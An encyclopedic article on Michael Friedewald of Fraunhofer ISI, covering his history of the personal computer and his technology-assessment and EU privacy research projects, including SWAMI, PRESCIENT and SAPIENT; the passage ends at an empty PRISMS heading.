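# Michael Friedewald: from the history of computing to privacy research at Fraunhofer ISI

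## Studies in Aachen and career at Fraunhofer ISI

Michael Friedewald is a German technology researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI) in Karlsruhe, which studies new technologies and advises governments and companies. He trained in engineering, wrote his doctoral thesis on the history of the personal computer and has spent much of his career studying how computers affect privacy. He coordinates Forum Privatheit, a publicly funded German research network on privacy. The network's publications, as listed in Friedewald and Stapf's *Forschung für ein selbstbestimmtes Leben in der digitalen Welt* (2021), include a policy paper on the risks of AI for human self-determination. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp also lists articles he co-wrote on questions that lawmakers and data protection authorities have to settle. Several cover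 how an organization should examine risky data processing before it begins, and two, from 2022 and 2023, cover software that recognizes faces, voices, emotions and illnesses.

### Training and posts

Friedewald studied electrical engineering, economics and the history of science and technology at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in western Germany. According to his Fraunhofer ISI staff profile, *Dr. Michael Friedewald*, he was an assistant researcher at the university's Institute for Technical Informatics and Man-Machine Systems from 1992 to 1994. He then taught and worked on his doctorate at the university's Institute of the History of Science and Technology until 1999, when he joined Fraunhofer ISI as a scientist and consultant.

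He earned his doctorate with distinction. dblp dates his thesis, on the intellectual and technical roots of the personal computer, to 1999. The entry *Friedewald, Michael* in the research repository of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, ISI's parent organization, lists him as Dr.-Ing., the German doctorate in engineering. That is a little unexpected for a work of history, and Wolfgang Coy treats Friedewald as a historian of technology in *Zum Geleit*, his foreword to the published thesis. The Dr.-Ing. suggests that an engineering faculty awarded the degree, but neither the profile nor the repository entry names the faculty or the supervisor.

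In his first years in Karlsruhe, he worked on a survey of software development in Germany, which came out in 2001. Between 2001 and 2003 he also published with Knut Blind and Jakob Edler on who uses software patents and who benefits from them. From 2005 he published many articles on ambient intelligence, the idea of networked sensors and computers in everyday surroundings, and this work led him to privacy research.

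### Fraunhofer ISI and the business unit

The Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organization for applied research, set up the institute in 1972 to study the effects of new technology, while the physicists and engineers in its other institutes developed technology. The institute has about 270 staff and works on some 400 projects a year. Roughly forty percent of its contracts come from the German government, thirty percent from the European Union and twenty percent from companies and industrial associations. Clients therefore usually choose the research questions, which largely explains why Friedewald has published on so many subjects.

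Much of this work is technology assessment, research that tries to foresee the social, legal and economic effects of a technology so that policy can respond in time. It became an established method in Germany in the 1980s. An assessor typically describes the technology and its likely uses, works out who stands to gain or lose, checks which laws apply and sets out what a government could do. The timing is difficult because advice is most useful before many people have decided what to do with the technology, and its effects depend on those decisions.

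The institute has seven competence centers, divided by subject. The one for emerging technologies contains four business units, including Friedewald's, which covers information and communication technologies. The English staff profile lists him as "Coordinator of Business Unit", while the German author's notes that Friedewald and Stapf reproduce describe him as heading the unit ("leitet das Geschäftsfeld"). Both refer to the same job. A press release on idw, a German science news service, also gives the English title to Thomas Schmaltz, for the neighboring unit on industrial technologies, so "Coordinator" is evidently the institute's term for the person in charge of a unit, one level below the competence center.

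His day-to-day work is harder to establish than his output. The profile lists his fields as the impact of new technologies on privacy and security, surveillance technology, critical infrastructure, the internet of things, foresight and research policy. Most of his output is joint work. TAB (2010), a newsletter of the German parliament's technology assessment office, lists him as second of five authors on a 2008 book about the future of industrial work. A colleague's publication list at Fraunhofer ISI also includes him as one of eleven authors on a 2017 indicator of how innovative national economies are, and one of ten on a 2023 paper about anonymity in networked transport.

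The profile is undated and its newest dated publications are from 2017, so it is a poor guide to his current work. A November 2023 press release from Plattform Privatheit (2023), the wider network that Forum Privatheit joined in 2021, named him as the network's project coordinator and placed him in the competence center for new technologies. He was still writing for the institute in June 2025. The network's coordination project was due to end in December 2025 (Universität Kassel, *Scientific Coordination and Moderation of the “Platform Privacy” (PlattformPrivat)*), but the network was still active in February 2026, when it was calling for better data protection for children (*Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Plattform Privatheit’*, 2026). He therefore probably still has the coordinating role, but it is less certain that he still heads the business unit.

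### Ubiquitous computing for the Bundestag, 2009–2010

A study of ubiquitous computing for the German parliament, the Bundestag, is the best example of how Friedewald and his colleagues carry out an assessment. The committee for culture and media asked for it. The committee for education, research and technology assessment then commissioned it from the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), an independent scientific body that a research institute in Karlsruhe has run for parliament since 1990. In the foreword to the parliamentary edition, Deutscher Bundestag's *Zukunftsreport* (2010), the committee explains that the subject was plainly important and that many technical, legal and security problems were still open. It wanted to know where innovation was likely and what room politicians had to shape it. Friedewald and four co-authors did the work. An English summary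 is dated May 2009, and the parliamentary edition and a book followed in 2010.

Ubiquitous computing means putting small processors, sensors and radio links into ordinary objects until computing is everywhere and hardly anyone notices it. A crate with this equipment can record its location, what is next to it and what has happened to it in transit. Most real applications at the time relied on radio frequency identification (RFID). An RFID chip has an antenna, holds a unique number and costs from a few cents to more than 100 euros. A reader picks up the number by radio from up to several meters away, and the operator looks it up in a database that can hold any amount of further detail. The privacy problem arises from this lookup, because a database can attach the same detail to a person as to a crate.

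In *Ubiquitous Computing* (2009), Friedewald, Raabe and colleagues weighed the technology's expected benefits against the obstacles in retail, manufacturing, logistics, personal identification, healthcare and transport. In retail, the chips were still too expensive for cheap goods, and the firms that would have to pay were often not the ones that would profit. Friedewald and his colleagues expected small specialist shops and employees with low qualifications to lose out. They considered healthcare the most difficult field because medical data are so sensitive and nobody had settled how health insurance would pay for the systems. In transport, they noted that services meant to strengthen individual travelers may reduce their autonomy in the long run, because detailed traffic data also make it possible to reward or penalize people for using certain roads at certain times.

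They also analyzed how the national daily papers had covered the subject since the first occasional articles in 1997. Coverage had followed a familiar pattern, moving from uncritical praise to excessive criticism and then to a more realistic view. The newspapers tended to present surveillance as a sacrifice needed for security and seldom discussed to what extent more monitoring prevents anything, an observation that still holds up well.

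The legal part of the study focuses on informational self-determination, the right in German constitutional law to decide in principle who may use one's personal data and for what. The Federal Constitutional Court established this right in a 1983 judgment on the national census and has derived several duties from it. Anyone who processes personal data must specify the purpose beforehand and collect only what that purpose requires. Where processing is based on consent, people must know what they are agreeing to. People can also demand to see their data and have errors corrected.

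Friedewald and colleagues found that ubiquitous computing conflicts with nearly all of this. If a system is to help people spontaneously and without their noticing, its operator can hardly define the purpose in advance or keep interrupting them for consent. Rights of access and correction mean little when the processing is too complex for anyone to follow, and responsibility becomes diffuse when so many firms take part. They suspected that the problem dated from the origins of the Federal Data Protection Act, whose framers seem to have assumed a small number of applications that would change little. That was a fair description of public administration in the 1970s.

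Their proposals were fairly moderate. Because forecasts were so uncertain, they were willing to let industry regulate itself at first, provided that the state set targets and kept the power to step in. They wanted the law to cover even simple RFID chips explicitly, and they regarded class actions and a separate data protection act for employees as useful options. They also wanted a legal duty to build data protection into the technology through a minimum set of access restrictions, which users could then adjust with their own software. They expected the uses that make businesses more efficient to prevail in the medium term, while many services for citizens had not yet been shown to be useful. In its short description of the study, TAB also concluded that business, society and politics still had much work to do before the technology would be economically attractive and socially acceptable.

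In hindsight, the emphasis on RFID looks somewhat misplaced, since the smartphone became the sensor that most people carry. The study's legal analysis has held up better. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in 2016 and has applied it since 2018. Article 25 requires data protection by design, much as the study had recommended in general terms. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to the people concerned and the measures to reduce those risks, before any high-risk processing. But the regulation also kept purpose limitation and data minimization, and these principles are still as hard to reconcile with computers that work unnoticed in the background as the study found in 2009.

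### Quantum communication, 2025

A more recent report, *Application Perspectives in Quantum Communication* (Schmaltz, Endo et al., 2025), is more about technical secrecy than privacy law. It examines who might use a new way of distributing encryption keys. Schmaltz coordinated the work, and Friedewald was one of eleven authors, seven of them from Fraunhofer ISI and the rest from two other Fraunhofer institutes and the German standards body DIN. The federal research ministry funded the report as part of a national umbrella project on quantum communication.

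Two parties who already share a secret key can communicate safely, but getting the key to both of them is complicated. Most systems therefore use asymmetric methods, which need no shared secret in advance and rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot easily solve. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them, and experts think one is likely to do so before 2040. One remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses new algorithms that run on existing equipment but still rest on mathematical assumptions. The other is quantum key distribution, in which the parties generate a shared key from quantum states, typically of single photons. Measuring such a state disturbs it, so an eavesdropper leaves traces.

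The study drew on the literature, the relevant regulation, more than 35 interviews in sectors from banking to defense, and a workshop with experts to test its first findings. It found the technology promising but not ready. The technology reaches about 100 kilometers over optical fiber. Longer routes need intermediate stations that users have to trust, which creates a new point of attack. According to the study, quantum repeaters, which could replace these stations, were unlikely to reach the market before 2035. The technology is also expensive because it needs fibers that carry no ordinary telecommunications traffic. No device had been certified or approved in Europe.

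Need and ability to pay differed between sectors. Hospitals and other medical users have an extremely high demand for long-term confidentiality but lack the resources. Governments are the most obvious customers, but they depend on approved products, and Schmaltz and colleagues thought significant government use unlikely before 2030. Armed forces have an advantage because they often deliver keys by courier already and could house the intermediate stations on their own sites. Banks have the money and fewer rules to satisfy than public bodies, but they are cautious about new technology. Schmaltz and colleagues expected the earliest uses to be links between data centers and transfers within and between banks. In several sectors, they considered a combination with post-quantum cryptography likely.

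As in the Bundestag study, the analysis proceeds sector by sector and identifies costs and missing standards among the main obstacles. The eleven authors took joint responsibility for the content, so these judgments are not Friedewald's alone.

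## The dissertation on the computer as tool and medium

Friedewald's doctoral thesis is mainly a history of how people have used computers. It came out as a book in 1999. The corrected second edition, *Der Computer als Werkzeug und Medium* ("The Computer as Tool and Medium", 2008), has 497 pages and belongs to an Aachen series on the history of science and technology in the twentieth century.

For almost forty years, "computer" meant a mainframe, a machine so large and expensive that only big companies, government agencies and the military could afford one. The United States had about 240 of them in 1955 and an estimated 165,000 in 1974. A personal computer has essentially the same logical structure and the same kinds of electronic parts, but Friedewald argues that it came from an entirely different culture. In his account, the two lines developed side by side from about 1940, but historians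 had written much about the mainframe and very little about the early history of the personal computer.

Friedewald asks in what cultural setting the idea of a personal information machine arose, and how other fields of science and technology changed it. He then asks by what steps engineers turned a calculating machine into a universal medium. Finally, he looks for where the history of the idea and the history of the engineering met, and for the problems and methods that were unique to the personal computer. His main claim is that the computer revolution, if there was one, took place in the ideas that people realized in software and much less in the hardware, though he accepts that it makes no sense to study one without the other.

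Most earlier histories of the personal computer began either with Intel's microprocessor of 1971, followed by ever faster chips and larger memories, or with the hackers, idealistic young programmers who wanted to bring computing to everybody. Friedewald objects that both accounts overlook the experience with larger machines that the developers and users of the first microprocessors already had. He also thinks that each account repeats the ideology of a group that took part in the events. He considers the journalist Steven Levy's *Hackers* (1984) soundly researched but full of unreflective hero stories. He writes that Levy's later book on the Apple Macintosh comes closest to his own argument but presents the Macintosh as the inevitable end point of everything since 1945.

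Friedewald insists on a separate culture, but he also faults his rivals for missing how much the personal computer owed to big shared machines. These two points are compatible only if "culture" refers to ideas about use and has little to do with the size of the machine. He does use the word this way, since most of his examples from before 1970 ran on very large computers.

### Actor-network theory and the Leitbild

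In the 1940s and 1950s, computing was a small field whose leading figures often knew each other. They exchanged ideas at summer schools and in research reports that circulated in small numbers. The US Department of Defense later helped keep the circle small by concentrating its money on a few elite universities. Friedewald therefore puts the actors at the center of his study and borrows from actor-network theory, which the sociologist Michel Callon began to develop in Paris in the early 1980s. According to this theory, a technology takes shape as a network forms between actors, which can be people, institutions, machines or abstract ideas. Their relations keep changing, so any stability is temporary.

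Friedewald uses four concepts from the theory. Enrolment means recruiting new members into the network. The negotiation space is the room in which actors can establish lasting projects. Translation means the tactics they use to turn their aims into programs of action. An obligatory point of passage is a link that communication in the network has to go through. The Pentagon office that funded interactive computing in the 1960s is a good example of such a link.

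To analyse the ideas themselves, he uses the concept of the Leitbild, a guiding image of what a technology should be that its developers share. Meinolf Dierkes and colleagues had worked out the concept in 1992. A Leitbild combines what people think is feasible with what they think is desirable, and it makes communication easier in a field that still lacks settled terms. It needs enough followers, has to seem self-evident and must make sense to people from different disciplines. Friedewald considers the concept especially useful for computers because software can make the same machine do almost anything a programmer can express as an algorithm, so a great deal depends on what the developers imagine.

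He also distinguishes guiding ideas by how long they last. Some are habits and values that people absorb through their education and seldom discuss. Others arise from a chance meeting or a tight budget and soon disappear. The Leitbild proper lies between these extremes. Developers think about it and promote it, often with great commitment, so a historian can find it in interviews and programmatic texts.

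Friedewald himself calls the concept contested. Some sociologists had hoped to use Leitbilder to steer technology gently, but he uses the concept only for analysis. However, people often write programmatic texts to obtain money, so such a text may reflect what impressed a sponsor as much as what guided an engineer. One of Friedewald's own key documents, which he reprints in the book, is a text of this kind. In this memorandum of December 1972, the computer scientist Butler Lampson tried to interest his managers at Xerox in building a new computer.

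### Automaton, tool and medium

Friedewald identifies three guiding images (Leitbilder) of the computer. As an automaton, it carries out a long series of operations according to a fixed scheme, as the machines of the late 1940s did with numerical calculations. As a tool, it produces results that depend mainly on what the user enters. As a medium, it lets people express themselves or communicate.

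Word processing shows when a program counts as a tool. The program supplies functions for writing, formatting and printing, but the user combines them and decides what the text contains and how it looks. The user also keeps the text in view and sees every change at once. By contrast, a payroll program goes through the same steps every month and leaves the clerk little to decide. Friedewald adds that the comparison with ordinary tools is limited, because a hammer has one function, whereas a computer can become any tool or automaton if someone writes the program. Whether it is a tool or an automaton depends more on the programming than on the hardware, and this is probably his best argument for putting software first.

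The idea of the computer as a medium is less obvious. A programmer decides in advance which inputs an interactive program accepts and how it responds to them. Friedewald concludes that the user is really communicating with the programmer through the computer, even though the program seems to respond like a partner. From the late 1960s, larger memories and networks broadened the idea of a medium because people could share data and work together on connected machines. Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox, described the computer as a medium that can imitate all other media, even ones that could not physically exist.

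A single machine can fit all three of these views, which do not follow one another in time. A word processor is a tool for its user, but it relies on automatic routines that search text and draw images on the screen. Once the computer is on a network, it also serves as a medium, because the user can send the text to a colleague.

*Computer Power to the People!* (Friedewald, 2007) credits the scheme to a 1995 article by Wolfgang Coy, the computer scientist who wrote the foreword to Friedewald's book. The 2007 article also makes the scheme look more like a sequence. Friedewald writes that most computers were automata until the 1970s, and that a new Leitbild of the computer as "tool and medium" then put people at the center.

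### From Vannevar Bush to Xerox

Friedewald begins with Vannevar Bush, an engineer who organized much of American research during the Second World War. Bush worried that scientists could no longer keep up with the growing mass of publications. In his 1945 essay *As We May Think*, he proposed the Memex, a device for storing a person's books, files and correspondence and connecting them by trails of association, much like today's links. Nobody ever built it. In *Die fortwährende Konstruktion des Computernutzers* (2003), an article on how developers imagined their users, Friedewald emphasizes that Bush wanted to relieve human thinking, not imitate it. He also describes Bush as a technocrat who thought experts should make the important decisions and needed quick access to all relevant knowledge. In his foreword, Coy adds that Bush deeply distrusted digital computers and planned the Memex as a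 digitally controlled archive of analog texts and pictures.

The next case is Whirlwind, a computer that Jay Forrester and his team developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Forrester had encountered cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and he wanted a computer that could control processes as well as calculate. In such a system, the human operator is part of the feedback loop. In the 1950s, Whirlwind led to SAGE, the first computer-based air defense system. Its typical operators were soldiers with no training in computing, so the engineers had to design a way for them to work directly with the machine. They developed screens for text and graphics and a light pen for pointing at items on the screen.

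Most other users were losing direct contact with the computer at this time. In the late 1940s, the same people had often programmed the machine, operated it and used the results. A decade later, users handed in stacks of punched cards at a computer center, where operators fed them into the machine one after another. J. C. R. Licklider, an experimental psychologist at MIT who had worked on SAGE, wanted to restore that contact. He became able to fund such work in October 1962, when he took over the computing office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

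The solution was time-sharing. Processors had become so fast that they spent much of their time waiting for input and output. A time-sharing operating system divided the processor's time among many people at once, so that each person, at a teleprinter near their own desk, felt as if they had the machine to themselves. Friedewald counts this as an important step towards the personal computer, although the machine was still large and shared.

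Licklider thought of the computer more as a colleague than as a medium. In 1960 he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a long period first in which people and computers would make the main advances together. According to Friedewald, the idea of the computer as a partner lost ground during the 1960s as artificial intelligence fell far short of its goals. Robert Taylor, who later ran the same ARPA office, said in a 1989 interview that he had funded the field because it stimulated other research, not because he shared its researchers' expectations.

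Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California took the idea of the computer as a tool furthest. He built on the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's thesis that language shapes thought, and suspected that technical devices do so too. If he was right, a computer that rearranged symbols on a screen could raise human thinking to a new level. He planned to do this by "bootstrapping", in which his team used its own tools and methods to develop better ones. In 2000, Friedewald published an article about Engelbart and Licklider, on the computer as an amplifier of intelligence. He cited it in 2003 for the view that Engelbart saw people and technology as changing each other as they developed.

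Engelbart wrote in 1962 about an interface across which human and machine processes exchange energy. But Hellige points out in *Krisen und Innovationsphasen* that Engelbart and Licklider were already criticizing the idea of a dividing line between person and machine in 1962 and 1963. Systems engineers later treated the human-machine interface as just one of many transfer points in a system.

Engelbart's team presented its system in San Francisco in December 1968. In ninety minutes, Engelbart showed the audience how to edit text with a mouse and keyboard, follow cross-references and work on a document with someone in another place. The demonstration was greatly admired but did not lead to wide use. Friedewald blames changes in Pentagon funding, progress in hardware and Engelbart's excessive ambitions. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) is about this failure.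 One of the problems was a service center for ARPA's new computer network, which Engelbart had agreed to run. He hoped the network would create a community, while ARPA mainly wanted to make economical use of the computers it had paid for. Some of his staff thought a research laboratory should not be providing a service.

The last research case is the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where Taylor brought together several people from the earlier projects. They built the Alto in 1973, along with a local network, a laser printer and programs for writing, page layout and drawing. They had noticed that much of the knowledge about office work is informal and spread across many people, which makes the work hard to automate, so they concentrated on adapting the system to the individual and on communication, for example by electronic mail. Kay's group developed the language Smalltalk so that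 children could program. Kay had learned from the psychologist Jerome Bruner that people take in knowledge through action, images and symbols, and he wanted an interface that used all three. Users could move things with the mouse, recognize windows and icons, and write programs in Smalltalk.

The two laboratories had different users in mind. Engelbart expected people to train for a long time and then work very efficiently. They had to remember which mode his system was in, because the same input could have different effects in different modes. Larry Tesler at PARC watched secretaries learning to use text editors of this kind and decided that the modes should be removed. Kay and Tesler's approach prevailed, but Friedewald does not treat this as pure progress. He notes that even Kay later thought the industry had put too much emphasis on ease of use.

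### Why the projects failed

Friedewald calls the early history of the personal computer, up to the beginning of the 1980s, a history of ambitious research projects that all eventually failed. He writes that none of the projects he describes succeeded outside science. SAGE was obsolete when it went into operation. Engelbart's laboratory lost its staff and its money soon after the famous demonstration, and Xerox could not turn its technology into a profitable product. In 1981 Xerox released the Star, a workstation with a highly developed graphical interface, but few people bought it.

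This is a useful corrective to histories in which every good idea leads straight to a product, but it is a little too sweeping. Lampson and his colleague Charles Thacker had earlier worked on a time-sharing system at Berkeley, and Friedewald himself reports that Scientific Data Systems sold it successfully as the SDS 940. Engelbart's laboratory used one until 1971. The ideas also survived because people took them to new jobs. Some of Engelbart's former staff went to PARC, and Tesler moved from there to Apple. The network approach works well here because it helps show how a project can fail while the connections it has created remain useful.

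The commercial breakthrough came from young companies that were willing to take risks and believed in cheap computers for everyone. Friedewald also mentions that the general public had become more open to computers and that the semiconductor and computer industries had changed massively since 1970. His account therefore includes some of what he criticizes in the rival histories. His guiding images explain very well why a personal computer has a screen, a mouse and windows, but they explain much less about why it became cheap enough to buy, which is hard to explain without the microprocessor. The hackers also reappear in the 2007 article, where he describes PARC scientists going to meetings of the Homebrew Computer Club, whose members included the later founders of Apple.

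In his foreword, Coy credits above all VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program on the market, with turning the personal computer from a hobby device into an everyday technology. This supports Friedewald's view that software mattered most. But according to Coy, nothing like VisiCalc had existed on mainframes or minicomputers, so it does not fit easily into a line of development from Bush to Xerox.

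In 2007, Friedewald was more skeptical about guiding images (Leitbilder) than the book's emphasis on them would suggest. He writes that users and the market decide whether a device succeeds, based on its usefulness and cost, and that the right Leitbild does not guarantee success. He also observes that the researchers' revolutionary ideals were at odds with their employers, which all belonged to the American military-industrial-academic complex. A Leitbild can therefore help us understand what a small group wanted to build, but it is a poor guide to what its sponsors wanted or what customers would buy.

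### Limits and later use

Friedewald admits that his account is episodic and covers only the United States. He justifies this by arguing that European universities and companies had hardly taken up interactive computing in the early 1970s. The exceptions he names, such as Niklaus Wirth's Lilith workstation in Zurich, mostly came years later than their American counterparts and had no real influence on them. This defense is reasonable for a history of influence but weaker for his question about culture, because a European comparison could have shown which of these ideas were specifically American. Coy gently makes a related point by adding the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse to those who had an early inkling of the personal computer.

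The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Friedewald picked examples that show particularly clearly how ideas became guiding images (Leitbilder). They illustrate his thesis but cannot really test it, since he would also need cases in which developers shared a strong Leitbild and it had no effect on what they built.

Coy praises the book for showing the breaks in this history as well as its continuity, and for going well beyond the usual journalistic accounts. He is hardly a neutral judge, since the basic scheme is his. *Das Ding namens Computer*, a later study of how scholars talk about computers, is more critical. It cites Friedewald's book for the view that the computer is both tool and medium, and his 2007 article for the development from calculating machine to medium. It objects that such debates focus on concepts like "medium" and pay little attention to the computer as a thing that people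 encounter in daily life. This seems a fair criticism of the scheme, but less so of the case studies, which discuss light pens, mice and screens at length.

Friedewald also came to see that a successful guiding image can become an obstacle. In the 2003 article, he wrote that the desktop metaphor had helped office workers who had never used a computer, but that many younger people had since grown up with computers and no longer needed it. He expected computers to disappear into everyday objects and software agents to carry out spoken requests. To do this, the agents would constantly record what users did and work out their preferences and goals. At that point he discussed such recording only as a way of making computers easier to use and did not mention privacy.

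## European projects on privacy and surveillance

Two years after his article on software agents, Friedewald began studying the dangers of constant recording in SWAMI (2005–2006), the first of four projects that the European Commission funded. The others were PRESCIENT (2010–2013), SAPIENT (2011–2014) and PRISMS (2012–2015). In such projects, research groups from several countries apply for money together and divide the work, and one of them coordinates it.

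Friedewald coordinated SAPIENT and PRISMS, according to the *Final Report Summary* that each project's partners wrote for CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. *PRESCIENT*, a copy of the EU's data on that project, lists him as the contact person at Fraunhofer, the coordinating organization. His role in SWAMI is less clear. Times Higher Education's *FP6 project targets 'safeguards in a world of ambient intelligence'* names only Fraunhofer ISI as coordinator. *Safeguards in a world of ambient intelligence (SWAMI)* (2005), a report for the project's first expert workshop in Brussels, lists him first among its editors, which suggests but does not prove that he had a leading part. Trilateral Research, a London consultancy, took part in all four projects, so the same small group developed many of the ideas, and few of them are Friedewald's alone.

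### SWAMI and its dark scenarios

SWAMI ("Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence") ran for 18 months from February 2005. *The dark side of ambient intelligence*, a survey article from the project, lists five partners: Fraunhofer ISI, Trilateral, the Technical Research Center of Finland, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the European Commission's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies in Spain. Public funders had already spent hundreds of millions of euros on ambient intelligence, according to CORDIS's *Personal data protection vital to future civil liberties*, and most published visions of it were optimistic. CORDIS's *The potential dangers of ambient intelligence* gives a typical example, in which people buy a car with a mobile phone and need no driving license because the car already has the information.

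The SWAMI partners wrote "dark" scenarios instead. They first reviewed existing projects, studies and roadmaps to find out what developers were planning. They then wrote four stories set in a future where ambient intelligence is part of everyday life and something goes wrong. They analyzed all four with the same structured method and examined how existing law would deal with the events. They then looked for technical, socio-economic and legal safeguards. The plan in CORDIS also included two workshops where outside experts could test the findings before the partners presented their options to the Commission.

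One of the stories is about a company that collects personal data from ambient intelligence networks and sells them. Thieves steal the data. The company, which dominates its market, tries to hide the theft but ends up in court two years later. The failure is serious because a single company holds a great deal of information about people who have hardly noticed its collection, and because the victims cannot protect themselves as long as they know nothing of the theft. A technical safeguard is to store less data and restrict who can open the files. A socio-economic one is to make customers more aware of what such companies do, so that a good reputation for security is worth money. The legal safeguard is a duty to disclose the theft. Under the GDPR, which has since introduced such a duty, a company must normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours and must also tell the people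 affected if the risk to them is high.

Wright, Gutwirth, Friedewald and three co-authors published the scenarios and recommendations as a book in 2008. It covers threats to privacy, identity, trust, security and inclusion. Scenarios are good for turning a vague worry into a case that a lawyer or an engineer can work on. They are much weaker as forecasts, because a story can be plausible in every detail and still very unlikely. The choice of failures also largely determines which safeguards are found.

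### PRESCIENT and the seven types of privacy

PRESCIENT ran from January 2010 to March 2013 and cost about €1.26 million, of which the EU paid just under €1 million. Fraunhofer's partners were Trilateral, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the Centre for Science, Society and Citizenship in Rome. The four partners wanted to identify the privacy problems of new technologies early, and began by examining the concepts involved.

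In CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for PRESCIENT, the partners insist that privacy and data protection are distinct. They call the legal right to privacy an "opacity tool" because it determines which intrusions into a person's life are lawful. Data protection is a "transparency tool" that generally allows organizations to process personal data but attaches conditions. It applies whether or not the processing invades anyone's privacy. A technology can therefore comply with data protection law and still be objectionable for other reasons.

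Finn, Wright and Friedewald tried to say what these other reasons might be in *Seven Types of Privacy* (2013), a book chapter about much the same technologies. They started from four categories that the privacy scholar Roger Clarke set out in 1997 and extended them to seven.

| Type of privacy | What it protects | Relation to Clarke's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The body and its characteristics, such as genetic codes and biometrics | Taken over |
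| Behavior and action | Sexual habits, politics and religious practice, in public as well as in private | Extended |
| Communication | Letters, calls, e-mail and conversations | Taken over |
| Data and image | Control over personal data, including pictures | Extended to images |
| Thoughts and feelings | The freedom not to reveal what one thinks or feels | New |
| Location and space | Moving about without identification or tracking, and solitude at home, in a car or in an office | New as a separate type |
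| Association | Meeting and joining others without monitoring | New |

The paper argues for a list of things to protect, because a list of known harms always comes too late. It compares the two approaches to recognizing a right to life and outlawing murder. A right to life also obliges governments and companies to consider less obvious dangers.

One of their six technologies is the airport body scanner, which produces an image of the body beneath the clothes. It affects privacy of the person because it can show a passenger's naked body and medical conditions. It affects privacy of behavior because it can reveal cosmetic surgery or an implant that the passenger would rather not mention. It also affects privacy of data and image. The US Transportation Security Administration said that its airport scanners did not store or transmit pictures, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign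 group, learned through a freedom of information request that the machines could do both, though the function was switched off at airports.

Clarke's categories would have covered most of this, and for the scanner the longer list adds only an explicit mention of images. The longer list is more useful for a drone over a demonstration, which can record where people go and whom they meet. But it adds less than it seems to even here, because Clarke had already included freedom from systematic monitoring in public places under personal behavior. Thoughts and feelings are the clearest addition. Friedewald returned to them in a 2014 paper listed by Fraunhofer ISI, in which he, Dara Hallinan, Philip Schütz and Paul de Hert asked whether data protection law is outdated for "neurodata", or data about the brain.

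In *A Typology of Privacy* (2017), Koops, Newell and colleagues discussed this classification among others and criticized existing ones as often "somewhat haphazard". They argued that a classification without clear-cut distinctions is a list of relevant aspects, not a real typology. They compared the constitutions and privacy scholarship of nine countries and arrived at eight types: bodily, intellectual, spatial, decisional, communicational, associational, proprietary and behavioral privacy. Informational privacy is a ninth type that overlaps with all the others, since information about any part of life can become known.

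Finn and colleagues had partly answered this in advance. They admitted that their types overlap, and suggested that the concept may need to be imprecise to keep up with technology. Koops and colleagues also concede that nobody can avoid overlap completely, and most of their types have a close counterpart among the seven. Clarke objects to their method because laws often fall short of what people need, so a typology based on law may restrict policy analysis. The seven types have also proved usable. SAPIENT's partners wanted assessors of large surveillance projects to check all seven, and in *Privacy principles, risks and harms*, Wright and Raab (2014) worked out principles for the kinds of privacy that data protection leaves aside.

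These are good replies for a checklist, where an omission may do much more harm than an overlap. They are less convincing for a theory, because if each new technology can add a type, the list is almost as reactive as the lists of harms it was supposed to replace.

### SAPIENT and surveillance impact assessment

SAPIENT started in February 2011 and took 42 months instead of the planned 36. It dealt with "smart" surveillance, in which software combines data from cameras, sensors and databases and automatically selects what to flag. An operator looks only when the system raises an alarm. The system can still interfere with the privacy of people who never trigger one because, as SAPIENT's lawyers pointed out, the European Court of Human Rights already regards storing information about a person's private life as an interference, even if nobody ever uses it.

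SAPIENT's main product was a method for assessing a surveillance system before anyone builds or buys it. Privacy impact assessments already existed in several countries, but most of them concentrated on personal data. The SAPIENT partners added the social, economic, political, legal and ethical effects of surveillance and wanted more groups to have a say. Developers, buyers and regulators can all carry out the assessment. Its three principles are that the system must be lawful, that it must be ethically defensible, and that no alternative may be more cost-effective once social and political costs are included.

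In the preparation phase, the organization decides whether it needs an assessment, appoints a team, describes the system and its scope, checks that the system complies with the law, and identifies the people and groups it affects. For smart cameras at a railway station, these might include passengers, staff, shopkeepers, the police and homeless people who spend the night there.

In the second phase, the team analyses the risks. It consults those affected and asks what is worth protecting and which "feared events" could damage it. At the station, for example, the software might repeatedly report homeless people as suspicious. The team estimates how far the damage would reach and how serious it would be. It then examines the equipment and databases involved, their weak points, and who or what could cause the event, including the operator's own staff. It enters the results in a risk map, which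 ranks the risks by likelihood and severity.

In the last phase, the team decides how to reduce, avoid, share or insure against each risk. It publishes a report and records whether the organization acts on the recommendations. An auditor checks the assessment, and the team updates it when the system changes. The partners also wanted a regulator to approve mass surveillance systems before they go into operation.

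The partners then invited 140 companies to try the method for free and received three replies. Their guide was 41 pages long, so they cut it to ten. The participants mostly preferred an open discussion to estimating the likelihood and severity of hypothetical events, and the partners came to see comments from independent outsiders as essential. They recommended the short version for small projects but still believed large ones need the full procedure.

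The poor response is probably the most informative result, because it suggests that few companies will examine their own surveillance voluntarily. Those with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to do so. This is a strong argument for making it a legal duty. The Commission had already proposed a narrower duty, the data protection impact assessment, in its 2012 draft of the GDPR.

SAPIENT also held three workshops, on border control, personalized advertising and public spaces, and Friedewald edited the resulting report, *Engaging stakeholders and civil society in the assessment of surveillance practices* (2012). The SAPIENT method requires consultation, but civil society groups objected that they lack the staff to take part on equal terms with companies. They also feared that an organization could ignore their advice and still claim they had approved its assessment.

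### PRISMS and the privacy-security trade-off

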